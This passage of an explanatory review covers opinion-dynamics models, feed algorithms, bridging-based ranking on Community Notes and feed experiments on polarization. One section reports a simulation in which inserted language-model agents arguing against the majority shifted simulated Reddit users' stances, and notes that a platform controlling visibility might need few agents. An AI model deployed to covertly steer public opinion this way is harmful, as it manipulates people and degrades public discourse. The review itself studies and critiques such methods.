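They tested their method on 548 Twitter users who had discussed an election in Delhi and 556 Reddit users who had posted about politics. The best network reduced P + D from 199.84 to 30.11 for the Twitter users. For the Reddit users, P + D fell by a factor of about 60,000, from 138.02 to 0.0022. A simplified version of the best Reddit network did equally well with 7,521 ties, fewer than the original 8,969.

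These figures come from a calculation, and no real user saw a different feed. The Reddit ties connect users who had posted in at least two of the same forums besides the politics forum, whether or not they had read each other's posts. The average user had about 32 ties, so if each tie has a strength of 1, a user's innate opinion makes up only about 3% of the opinion they express. This helps explain how rearranging the ties could almost eliminate differences of opinion. The best networks looked nearly random, so a company that copied them would have to replace many of the people its users had chosen to follow.

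The researchers also tried changing innate opinions directly, as targeted advertising might. In their basic version, the algorithm had a limited budget and could only lower opinions. People's opinions converged, but the average necessarily fell.

A less drastic approach is to recommend new connections. In *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations* (2023), Wang and Kleinberg showed that adding ties without weakening existing ones can never increase P + D. But a feed rarely works this way, because people have limited time and a post from a new contact usually displaces one from someone else.

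### When a recommender minimizes disagreement

Chitra and Musco studied a company with a more commercial objective. They assumed that users engage more with people they agree with, so the company adjusts the feed to minimize D. In their model, users' opinions settle, the company strengthens or weakens ties, and the two steps repeat. The overall change to the ties is limited, and each user's total amount of interaction must stay the same.

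When the company could change tie strengths by up to 50%, measured across the whole network, polarization increased about 700-fold among the Reddit users and 60-fold among the Twitter users. The measure squares distances, so a 700-fold increase means that people ended up about 26 times as far from the average. Such a large multiple is easier to reach if people start close together. Disagreement, which the company was trying to reduce, also rose among the Reddit users unless the company could make even larger changes.

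To explain this sensitivity, Chitra and Musco analysed a population split into two equal groups with innate opinions of −1 and 1. If each person has an average of k ties to the other group, the groups settle at about

±1 / (2k + 1)

With ten such ties per person, they settle at ±0.05, which is close to consensus. With five they settle at ±0.09, and with none they return to ±1. Cutting the ties from ten to five therefore makes polarization almost four times as high. The number of ties within each group makes no difference. Chitra and Musco call this state "fragile consensus".

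They also found that they could limit the harm by penalizing the company for concentrating its changes on a few ties, which encouraged it to spread them across the network. Polarization then rose by at most 4%, and disagreement by at most 5%.

In *Optimizing Social Network Interventions via Hypergradient-Based Recommender System Design*, Kühne, De Pasquale and colleagues (2025) trace much of the problem to the company's short-sightedness in choosing ties at each step as if opinions would stay the same. In their example, two users with innate opinions of 1 and 0 are joined by a tie of strength 1. Their opinions settle at 2/3 and 1/3, and disagreement is 0.111. The company weakens the tie to 0.8, expecting less disagreement, but the users' opinions move further apart and disagreement rises to 0.118. Strengthening the tie to 1.2 would have reduced disagreement to 0.104.

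Their own algorithm calculates how opinions will respond before it changes a tie. With changes to the Reddit network limited to 20%, it reduced polarization by 40.2% and disagreement by 21.5%. The short-sighted method increased polarization by 128.7% and disagreement by 41.4%.

Foresight does not always help, though. If the tie between the two users had started at 0.4, weakening it would have increased polarization but still reduced disagreement after their opinions had responded. A company can always minimize disagreement by separating people completely, so a better algorithm cannot make up for a badly chosen objective.

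### Whose opinions form the consensus

The outcome can depend more on one group than another even when polarization is low. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Consensus Disparity in Social and Information Networks*, Papachristou and Kleinberg (2025) propose a measure of this called consensus disparity. They calculate what everyone would express if one group's innate opinions were set to zero, do the same for the other group, and add up the squared differences between the two results.

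Papachristou and Kleinberg applied the measure to a network of American political blogs, giving all liberal blogs one innate opinion and all conservative blogs the opposite one. Polarization was only 0.1, but disparity was 1, the highest possible value. They infer that one ideological group dominates the consensus.

The figure does not support that inference. Take two people with innate opinions of 1 and −1 and a tie of strength 4.5, who settle at 0.1 and −0.1. The first person's innate opinion contributes 0.55 to their own expressed opinion and 0.45 to the other person's. The second person's contributes −0.55 to their own and −0.45 to the first person's. Neither dominates, because their contributions are equal in size and nearly cancel out in each expressed opinion. The same cancellation produces a disparity of 1 in any network with mutual ties where two groups have uniform and opposite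 innate opinions, regardless of who is connected to whom. In networks with mutual ties, every person's innate opinion also has the same total weight across the population. *Fast Computation and Optimization for Opinion-Based Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this property in its calculations.

High disparity means that a consensus would change if one group's opinions stopped counting. In the two-person example, removing the second person's opinion would move the pair from around 0 to around 0.5. This is a reason not to treat low polarization as proof of stable agreement. To find out whether one group has more influence than its size warrants, a company would need a model in which influence can be unequal, as in the example of groups A and B.

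Papachristou and Kleinberg also designed an algorithm to reduce disparity when a company is unsure which users belong to which group. It assumes the worst plausible assignment of users to groups. In tests on three networks, disparity fell modestly in some settings but rose in most.

### Steering at scale

Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle. Kühne and colleagues tested their algorithm on a network of 3,079,007 users, in which a neutral news agency paid to place its content in people's feeds and the algorithm set how much of it each user would see. On average, the agency's content could have a tenth of the weight of a user's innate opinion. The algorithm took about 11 minutes to find a solution that reduced polarization by 38.6%.

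The "users" were scientific articles, and the "follows" were citations. The researchers gave each article an innate opinion of −1 or 1 at random, whereas real people tend to follow others who resemble them. The test therefore shows how fast the algorithm is, but not how well it would work on a social network. The researchers also measured polarization as the average squared distance from 0, the agency's position. By that measure, a population in which everyone held an opinion of 1 would be as polarized as one split evenly between −1 and 1. A company that used this measure would be steering people towards the agency's view.

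Sun and colleagues speed up such calculations by sampling random paths through the network. Each path starts at one person and, at each person it reaches, either stops with probability 1/(1 + d), where d is that person's number of ties, or continues to a random neighbour. Over many paths from the same starting person, the innate opinions of the people where the paths stop average out to the starting person's expressed opinion. An algorithm can therefore estimate polarization from a sample of people without calculating everyone's opinion.

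### Simulated populations

In all these studies, the company changes who hears whom. One extension of the model adds an AI that edits messages between people. AI agents could also join the conversation. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, using language models in place of people. They created 200 agents based on the posting histories of Reddit users, including how often each user's stance had varied. They added 80 agents that always argued against the majority's initial stance and ran the discussion for 50 rounds.

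| Topic | Stance the added agents argued for | Share with that stance, without added agents | Share with that stance, with added agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| Brexit | In favour | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Further tests on abortion suggest that the effect depends on how many agents are added, how long they stay and how many people see their posts. Adding five or 20 agents made no detectable difference, but adding 40 did. When the researchers removed 80 agents after ten rounds, opinions mostly returned to where they would otherwise have been, while removing them after 30 rounds left a lasting shift of 5.5 percentage points. Visibility mattered more than the number of agents. In a population of 50, a single added agent raised opposition from 10.4% to 42.9% if everybody saw its posts. A platform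 controls visibility, so it might need far fewer agents than an outsider would.

He and colleagues attribute the differences between topics to the strength of the existing consensus, which they consider weak on capitalism and strong on feminism. This explanation does not fit their own results well, since without the added agents, 89.4% of the simulated population favoured capitalism and 79.5% favoured feminism. The language models' training may have made them more willing to criticize one than the other, in which case the results reflect the models more than the opinions of Reddit users.

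*Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), reports that language models can reproduce average differences between groups but may understate the variety within them. The models' responses to experiments correlate strongly with people's but often exaggerate the size of the effects. Simulations may therefore help a company decide which interventions to test, but a 33-point shift among language models is poor evidence that people would move as far.

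### What a company would need to observe

To use the Friedkin-Johnsen model on real users, a company would have to know who influences whom, how stubborn each person is, and each person's innate opinions. It can observe follows, replies and viewing time, but these record contact, not influence. It also cannot see conversations at home or at work.

Innate opinions are even harder to observe. Chitra and Musco estimated expressed opinions from the sentiment of users' posts, then solved the model's equation for the innate opinions that would have produced them. This method assumes the model is correct, so its results cannot be used to test the model.

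For example, a company might see that group A's current opinion is 0.36 and group B's is 0.76. Even if it knows that group B has an innate opinion of 0.8 and a stubbornness of 0.5, it could explain group A's opinion in at least two ways.

| A's innate opinion | A's stubbornness | Opinions of A and B at 10% influence | Opinions of A and B at 30% influence | Average at 30% influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
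| 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.36 and 0.76 | 0.488 and 0.728 | 0.608 |
| 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.36 and 0.76 | 0.41 and 0.71 | 0.560 |

Both explanations fit the current opinions perfectly, so the company could not tell from those opinions alone which is right. But only one predicts that closing the gap will move the average. The company could test this by changing the feed for some users and seeing whose opinions change.

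A company often sees only whether someone voted, clicked or approved. *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* (2026) studies a system that records only whether each person's opinion is above or below a threshold. Its method checks whether a given range of stubbornness values and initial opinions could have produced the recorded sequence. This can rule out some explanations, but yes-or-no records lose a lot of information. With a threshold of 0.5, group A would be recorded as "no" and group B as "yes" at both 10% and 30% influence, so the company would miss a 40% reduction in the gap between them.

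Doing damage may take less information. Starnini and colleagues describe research in which an attacker who knows only the network's structure, not anyone's opinions, can identify influential users and increase disagreement.

### How well the model fits people

The Friedkin-Johnsen model has better experimental support than most of its rivals. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites Friedkin and Bullo's view that it is the only model of its kind tested in a consistent series of experiments with people. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) describes one such series, with 30 groups of four people and 15 dilemmas about risk. Participants decided how confident they would need to be before choosing a risky option with a high payoff over a safer one. They also distributed chips to show how much weight they had given themselves and each other member, so the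 researchers could measure influence separately from opinions.

But *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) describes the model as validated only for small and medium-sized groups. Four people discussing a dilemma listen to each other and know they are meant to reach a view. Someone scrolling through a feed may ignore most of it and may have held their political opinions for decades.

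The model also only allows people to move towards the opinions they hear, so nobody can end up outside the range of the population's innate opinions. Polarization can still rise within that range. Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics of opinion polarization*, derive the conditions under which different versions of the model produce it. These conditions depend on people's ties and how open each person is to influence. Experiments suggest other routes to polarization. Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, showed 59 participants another person's answers to factual questions and how confident that person was. In a model based on how the participants revised their answers, a group can converge or split. *Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence*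 presents a theory, with a laboratory test, in which groups move apart without anyone trying to distance themselves from the other side.

Hearing opposing opinions could push people further from them, which is the most serious possibility for a company. Suppose groups A and B start with no contact and opinions of 0.2 and 0.8, and the company then arranges for each to get 5% of its influence from the other. The standard model predicts that they will settle at 0.296 and 0.776. If people instead moved away from the other group with the same strength, they would settle at 0.04 and 0.84. The gap would grow from 0.6 to 0.8, and the average would fall to 0.44 instead of rising to 0.536.

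Current evidence makes it less likely that disagreement pushes people's opinions further apart, but does not rule it out. *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* reports experiments that measured participants' opinions on a range of issues and how much they liked the people they disagreed with. Neither a large difference of opinion nor dislike pushed participants' opinions further away. In *Polarization on Social Media*, Keijzer, Mas and Flache (2024) found weak evidence of such a reaction, and only where disagreement was very large. In a simulation based on their estimates, showing people less personalized content reduced polarization. They warn that different assumptions about influence produce opposite predictions, and that models not calibrated with data can mislead.

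Some conclusions hold whether contact draws people's opinions together or pushes them apart. In the example, group A moves four times as far as group B in both cases, so a company that changes the gap between groups with different levels of stubbornness will usually change the average too. Minimizing disagreement between connected people also remains a poor way to unite a population, because a company can always reduce that disagreement by keeping opponents apart. The size of any effect, and whether more contact would narrow the gap, depend on how the company's users respond, which it can learn only by experimenting on them.

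## How does bridging-based ranking work, and what does it favour?

Bridging-based ranking needs only a record of who approves of what, which platforms already have, whereas algorithms based on the Friedkin-Johnsen model need estimates of who influences whom. X uses bridging-based ranking to choose which of its users' fact-checks to display, and Meta has adopted X's method. Much of the evidence about bridging therefore comes from fact-checking.

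### The goal and the signals

*Bridging Systems*, by Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, defines the goal of bridging as increasing "mutual understanding and trust across divides", so that people can argue productively, deliberate or cooperate. Both sides can keep their positions, because the aim is to improve relations rather than reach consensus. Bridging also differs from centrism. If far-left and far-right voters both like a post attacking a trade agreement that centrists support, a bridging algorithm may promote it.

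An algorithm can't observe trust when it ranks a post, so it uses a signal, which is a number calculated for each post to stand in for the post's effect on relations. The most common signal is diverse approval, which rates a post highly when people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. Ovadya and Thorburn give two reasons to expect this to help. Such approval seems to go with accuracy and good faith, and people may reconsider a view when someone they normally agree with endorses the other side's point.

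Two discussion platforms used versions of this signal before X did. YourView, an Australian policy forum, gave contributors more credibility when people who disagreed with them approved of their comments. Polis, which Taiwan's government has used for public consultations, groups participants by how they vote and highlights statements that every group supports. A company has to predict approval for new posts because nobody has rated them yet. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), which tested redesigned feeds, asked a language model how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post, although the researchers did not systematically validate its scores.

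Surveys are a second kind of signal. A platform could occasionally show users the feeling thermometer, link their answers to the posts they had just seen, and train a model to predict everyone else's answers. This comes closer to the goal because it measures attitudes towards people, but one post among hundreds will rarely change an answer by much. A third signal could come from a classifier that detects contempt or dehumanizing language. It can score a post before anyone has reacted to it, but a post without contempt does not necessarily build trust.

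Exposure to the other side is a poor signal because an opponent's insult counts as much as a fair argument. Ovadya and Thorburn cite research suggesting that showing people opposing posts indiscriminately can make relations worse. A company could therefore report doubled exposure to opponents as a success even if it had made its users more hostile.

Diverse approval has a weaker version of the same problem. It measures what people think of a post, and people on both sides can like a post without trusting each other any more. Only experiments on users can show whether promoting such posts improves relations.

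### The Community Notes algorithm

On X, volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the model that X fits to these ratings:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | The predicted rating of note n by user u |
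| μ | The average level of all ratings |
| i_u | How generous user u is compared with other raters |
| i_n | How helpful the note is once viewpoint and generosity are accounted for (the note's intercept) |
| f_u | The user's viewpoint, as a position on a line |
| f_n | The note's viewpoint, on the same line |

The product f_u · f_n is positive when the user and the note are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The algorithm has no data on how raters vote in elections. It chooses the values that best reproduce all the ratings, so people who rate the same notes alike get similar viewpoint values.

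For a single note, this amounts to fitting a straight line through a chart with raters' viewpoints along the bottom and their ratings up the side. The slope of the line is f_n and its height at viewpoint zero is i_n. X displays a note only if i_n is at least 0.40. Other checks include a limit on how partisan the note can be (f_n must lie between −0.5 and 0.5) and a minimum of four helpful ratings from each side.

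Suppose that 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1. Note A gets helpful ratings from 95% of the larger side and 10% of the smaller side. Note B gets them from 70% of both. In a simple vote, A wins by 78% to 70%. To keep the arithmetic simple, set μ and i_u to zero. Note A must then satisfy

i_n + f_n = 0.95 and i_n − f_n = 0.10

so its intercept is 0.525 and its viewpoint is 0.425. Note B has an intercept of 0.70 and a viewpoint of 0, so bridging prefers B. The model has attributed much of A's support to the fact that most raters share its viewpoint.

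Both notes' intercepts exceed 0.40 only because the example leaves out μ and i_u, which account for how people rate notes in general. If those two terms added up to 0.20, the notes' intercepts would be 0.325 and 0.50, and X would display only B.

In this example, the intercept is the average of the two sides' approval rates, regardless of how many raters each side has. Each of the 20 raters therefore counts as much as four of the 80. This stops a large group from winning by numbers alone, but it also means the system can reject a note that a majority overwhelmingly supports.

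An average is only one way to combine the two sides' ratings. Polis multiplies the groups' approval rates, according to *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025). *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) measures consensus by the approval rate of the group that approves least. The choice of method matters if we add a note C, which everyone on the larger side and 45% of the smaller side find helpful.

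| Note | Approval by each side | Simple vote | Average of the sides | Product | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% and 10% | 78% | 0.525 | 0.095 | 0.10 |
| B | 70% and 70% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| C | 100% and 45% | 89% | 0.725 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

None of the three bridging formulas ranks A first. The average ranks C first, because enthusiasm on one side can make up for reluctance on the other, while the other two formulas rank B first. A company that says it rewards agreement across a divide therefore still needs to specify how much reluctance it will tolerate.

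### After the switch from majority rule

X, then called Twitter, originally displayed a note when a large enough share of raters found it helpful. It replaced that rule with the bridging algorithm on 28 February 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it, using data on 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors.

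The estimated viewpoints of both raters and notes became less clearly divided into two camps. The researchers also mapped who rated whose notes positively or negatively, and asked ten independent evaluators to judge a random sample of 160 notes.

| Measure | Majority rule | Bridging |
|---|---|---|
| How cleanly contributors split into two opposing groups | 0.740 | 0.649 |
| Share of interactions that were negative | 0.320 | 0.390 |
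| Average helpfulness score from independent evaluators | 15.5 | 28.8 |

Contributors therefore became more negative about each other's notes, but their negativity followed party lines less closely. The algorithm classified fewer notes than majority rule had. The evaluators' scores nearly doubled, but with only 80 notes from each period, the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.155).

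The pattern also held among contributors active in both periods, so newcomers do not fully explain it. But the study had no comparison group, and the switch came four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. If many of the later notes were about the war, raters may have looked less divided because the subject had changed. Bertani and colleagues did not compare topics.

Another possible explanation is the programme's incentives. New contributors earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the final verdicts. Once the verdict depended on agreement across the divide, contributors who wanted to write notes had a reason to predict what the other side would accept. Bertani and colleagues suggest that the same incentive could account for the extra negativity, because spotting an obvious flaw takes less work than checking that a note's sources support its claims. Under either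 explanation, the study measured how volunteers rated notes, not what they thought of their opponents, and it did not cover the much larger public that only reads the notes.

### Few notes, and late

X displays few of the notes volunteers write. Selvam and colleagues counted 1.85 million notes up to January 2025, of which X had displayed 7.9% and rejected 4.0%. The other 88.1% were still waiting for more ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X now displays about 9%, on average 26 hours after the post went up. Meta displays 6% and has decided its system is too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to more countries.

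The delay matters because most posts spread quickly. Laprevotte cites studies in which displaying a note reduced the resharing of a misleading post by 45–62%, and others in which notes typically appeared after about 80% of the engagement had happened. If a note halves the remaining sharing after 80% has taken place, it prevents only about a tenth of the total.

Bridging is better at keeping out inaccurate notes than at getting accurate ones published. The notes that get published seem reliable. In one study that Laprevotte cites, medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. But *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation failed to win enough agreement to be published.

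Part of the shortfall comes from a technical choice. When the algorithm fits its model, it penalizes large intercepts, which keeps a note with a handful of lucky ratings from appearing. Laprevotte shows that the effect is the same as adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero to every note:

i_n = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings and r̄ is how far they exceed, on average, the model's prediction from the raters' generosity and viewpoints. Note B has an r̄ of 0.50 after subtracting the usual 0.20. It would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40 if its raters came equally from both sides, but about 55 if 80% came from one side, because the model would attribute some of the larger side's support to viewpoint.

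A favourable rating can also lower a note's intercept. Suppose B has 36 ratings from an evenly split group, and a 37th rater calls it helpful. If this person is so generous that "helpful" is only 0.10 above their usual rating, the intercept falls to 0.394 and B no longer qualifies.

Laprevotte found 529,847 notes that passed every other check in the core algorithm but had too low an intercept. About a third of them would eventually have qualified if they had kept receiving ratings of the same quality. But among those at least 180 days old, 69% received no ratings from established raters after their first three days.

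Laprevotte proposes displaying a note when its ratings are at least as strong as those of several notes that X has already displayed, judged by support, opposition and the number of raters on each side. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule would have added 35,945 notes, which a sample of raters graded about as highly as the notes that only X's algorithm displayed. It would have missed about a quarter of the notes that X displayed. For notes that both methods displayed, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours, a small gain against an average delay of 26 hours.

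Language communities with few raters face a larger obstacle. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found that X displayed 7.8% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.9% of all notes that had enough ratings to analyse. Adjusting for the number of ratings raised the Greek figure to 11.7%. X uses different versions of the algorithm for smaller language communities and for countries where the programme is new, but Stewart and colleagues found that the programme has still failed to catch on in some languages.

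### Which divide to bridge

A bridging algorithm promotes agreement across whatever divide it has identified. X's algorithm places all raters on a single line, which can hide other disagreements. Suppose that 90% of raters who trust public institutions find a note about vaccines helpful, but only 10% of those who distrust them do. If each political side contains equal numbers of both groups, each side's approval rate is 50%. On the political line, the note looks the same as a vague note that half of the raters in each group find helpful.

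Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line is enough by fitting the model to 212.9 million ratings. A second line reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, and a third by only another 0.3%. The first line corresponds roughly to left and right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine lie furthest from its centre. This interpretation is less certain than the existence of a second line, since it rests mainly on where topics fall along that line.

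Among notes that barely divided raters politically and had at least 100 ratings, X displayed 71.5% of those closest to the centre of the second line, but only 11.7% of those furthest from it. Some of the rejected notes may have been less helpful. Their intercepts were low in the two-line model too, so adding a line would not be enough to get them displayed under the current rule. X would have to decide how to use the extra information. Requiring agreement across both divides would be stricter than the current rule, and accepting agreement across either would be more lenient.

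Groups that belong to neither side can also lose out. Hafid and colleagues compare ways of choosing a few representative statements from online deliberations, and warn that consensus-seeking rules can ignore conflicting preferences and erase minority voices. Justified representation, a safeguard from voting theory, requires that when k statements are chosen for n participants, any group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same statement must include at least one person who approves of a chosen statement. With 100 participants and five chosen statements, this protects such groups of 20 or more.

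For example, 40 participants might be on the left, 40 on the right and 20 in a regional movement that rejects everything the other two agree on. A rule based only on agreement between left and right could choose five statements that no member of the movement supports. Justified representation would prevent this. In Hafid and colleagues' tests, no method did best on every democratic criterion. Their own method combines a stronger form of this safeguard with a preference for varied statements, and it achieved the best balance between proportional representation and diversity.

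Even a correctly chosen divide does not protect against a prejudice that both sides share. Ovadya and Thorburn give the example of people on the left and right who are prejudiced against the same disadvantaged group. Suppose this group makes up 5% of each side, and its members all reject a hostile post that 70% of everyone else on each side likes. Approval is 66.5% on both sides, so the post scores almost as well as note B. Treating the targeted group as a third side would lower the score, but somebody would first have to identify the group and decide that it deserved to count as a side. Ovadya and Thorburn conclude that bridging may need extra constraints, and acknowledge that some people think certain divides should not be bridged.

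### Bland content and controversial topics

People who disagree about politics often like the same recipes and animal videos. An algorithm that rewards approval from people with different views can fill a feed with such entertainment and score well without changing how anyone sees their opponents. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* avoided this by replacing political and social posts only with other political and social posts that scored well with both sides.

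In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues examined 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. They found that a simple version of bridging could raise the quality of the websites at the top of the ranking, but could also demote links about controversial topics.

For example, if 80% of both sides like a recipe, its average approval is 0.80. The best available article on abortion might appeal to 60% of one side and 30% of the other, which averages 0.45. The article would rank below the recipe even if it were the fairest ever written on the subject. "Censors" is a strong word for this, because the links remain available, but almost nobody may see a link far down a feed.

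Milli, Thorburn and colleagues suggest applying bridging within each topic. A company could compare articles about abortion only with each other, then give the topic a fixed share of the feed. The article with the broadest appeal would still be rewarded, and the subject would stay in the feed. But the company would have to decide how much attention each topic deserved, whereas the simple version of bridging favours whatever people already agree on by default.

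Topics don't compete directly in Community Notes, because each note only has to pass a threshold. Even so, Andreou and Sirivianos found large differences between topics. The last column of the table gives the average distance of each topic's notes from the centre of the political line.

| Topic | Share of notes displayed | Distance from political centre |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% | 0.27 |
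| Cryptocurrency | 22.2% | 0.25 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% | 0.31 |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 9.0% | 0.44 |
| Elections | 7.4% | 0.50 |
| Immigration | 6.7% | 0.53 |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% | 0.40 |

Proposed notes about scams are about four times as likely to be shown to readers as those about immigration. Some of this gap may be justified, because a fake giveaway is easier to disprove than a claim about the effects of migration. Topics were also identified by keywords, mostly in English, that could classify only 21% of notes. But if the aim is to help people who disagree, the method is least likely to show them notes on the topics that divide them most.

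### Coordinated manipulation

Bridging is harder to manipulate than a simple vote, because a group cannot win just by adding like-minded supporters. But the algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings, so a coordinated group can fake agreement between opponents. Selvam and colleagues, most of whom work or have worked on Community Notes at X, simulated this with real rating data. They found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the display threshold.

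That figure applies only to the core formula, and X has other safeguards. In response to the research, X also began to calculate a second score for each note, using only ratings it had requested from contributors. If this score differs too much from the one based on all ratings, X does not display the note. This reduces the influence of people who seek out a particular note to rate.

Groups can also suppress notes. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5–20% of raters, acting together, kept helpful notes from appearing. This weakness comes partly from the design, since any rule that requires both sides to agree gives each side something close to a veto. Raising the threshold would make false agreement harder to create, but it would also make vetoes easier and further slow an already slow system.

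### Letting communities pay for weight

*Prosocial Media* proposes a feed that would use bridging among many overlapping communities instead of across one national divide. A person might belong to a city, a church, a profession and a political party. For each community, the platform would classify a post as bridging if members broadly accept it, or as balancing if it represents one side of a debate among them.

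Users would see these classifications as labels, such as "Americans agree on" or "Americans are debating". A Republican might learn that a post was widely accepted among Republicans but divisive nationally. Weyl and colleagues hope the labels would correct the common mistake of assuming that nearly everyone agrees with a popular post in one's own feed.

The ranking starts with a score for each post m in each community c:

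ψ(m, c) = interest × max(bridging, balancing)

The formula takes the higher of the last two values, so a divisive post can score as well as a unifying one if it represents a significant side of a debate. The platform would link it to posts from the other side where possible. This approach could avoid demoting controversial topics.

A post's share of a user's attention is then proportional to

λ(user) × ψ(m, user) + Σ_c d(c) × λ(c) × ψ(m, c)

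where d(c) is the user's devotion to community c. The first term applies the same idea to the tensions within one person, such as someone with conservative religious views and progressive political ones. The weights λ are for sale. Users and communities can raise theirs by paying a subscription or accepting advertising.

Suppose Ana is equally devoted to her town and her trade union, so d is 0.5 for each, and ignore the personal term. The town's post scores 0.8 in the town and 0.2 in the union, and the union's post scores the reverse. If both communities have a weight of 1, each post gets half of Ana's attention. If the union pays to double its weight, the totals become 0.6 for the town's post and 0.9 for the union's. The union's post then gets 60% of her attention and the town's gets 40%, even though neither Ana nor the town has changed anything.

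The main attraction of the scheme is that payments from communities would give a platform a financial reason to promote posts that bring their members together, instead of whatever gets the most clicks. The main danger is that richer communities could buy more influence. Weyl and colleagues propose subsidies for communities that cannot pay, but the platform would then have to decide which communities qualified.

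Communities might also pay to spread posts that unite their members by attacking outsiders. A political party, for example, could pay to show its members a post attacking its opponents, even though the label would show that the post is bridging within the party but divisive in the country. Weyl and colleagues recognize that social cohesion can serve bad ends, citing evidence that the Nazi party tended to consolidate power fastest in the parts of Weimar Germany with the strongest social ties.

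The proposal is also untested. It needs software that can reliably identify communities, administrators who can represent them, and users who will manage their memberships, although only a small minority of users use the controls platforms already offer. The labels are the easiest part to test separately, since a platform could tell users which groups accept a post without selling influence over its ranking.

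## Do redesigned feeds reduce polarization?

Redesigned feeds can make people slightly less hostile to their political opponents. Researchers have tested this by changing what randomly chosen users see and asking how they feel about each party. The first large experiments found no effect on affective polarization. Two later experiments, which chose posts by tone or content, found changes of around 2 degrees on the feeling thermometer.

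### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta worked with academics on experiments that changed the feeds of consenting users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) replaced the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram with chronological order. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but affective polarization did not change significantly. An experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users, some of whom saw no reshared posts for three months, had a similar result (Princeton SPIA, 2023). *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) removed political ads for six weeks and found no detectable effect on polarization.

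*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports another experiment, which tested the theory that echo chambers polarize people. The researchers studied 23,377 Facebook users for three months. For the treatment group, they demoted everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. These sources supplied 36.2% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. The researchers found no effect on any of the eight political attitudes they measured, including affective polarization.

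The change may have been too indirect to matter. Politics made up only about 7% of what a typical Facebook user saw. Most of the posts that replaced like-minded ones came from sources with no clear leaning, not from the other side. Participants also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw.

The experiment could also have missed a small effect. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out only changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which is about 4 degrees on the thermometer gap if answers varied as much as in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. That later study found an average effect less than a quarter as large.

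Critics of the chronological-feed experiment point out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm during the study, which the published paper did not report. The control group therefore saw an unusual version of the feed. If the changes made that version less divisive, they would have hidden some of the difference between Facebook's usual feed and a chronological one.

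Switching an algorithm off may also do little because users keep following the accounts it led them to, as happened in an experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues. If participants who had moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one had gone back, their feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

That does not explain the results on hostility, because switching X's algorithm on did not change hostility either. An index of partisanship and affective polarization moved by only 0.004 standard deviations. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about parties are harder to shift in a few weeks than views on current events.

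### More and fewer hostile posts

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on X that, unlike these, selected posts by how hostile they were. *Science* published the study in 2025. The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans in the summer before the 2024 election, and 1,256 people completed the ten-day experiment. Participants installed a browser extension that sent each batch of posts to the researchers' server and displayed them in a new order.

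A language model checked every political post for eight things:

- hostility towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for political violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- unwillingness to associate with opponents
- biased treatment of politicized facts

A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds before the researchers changed anything.

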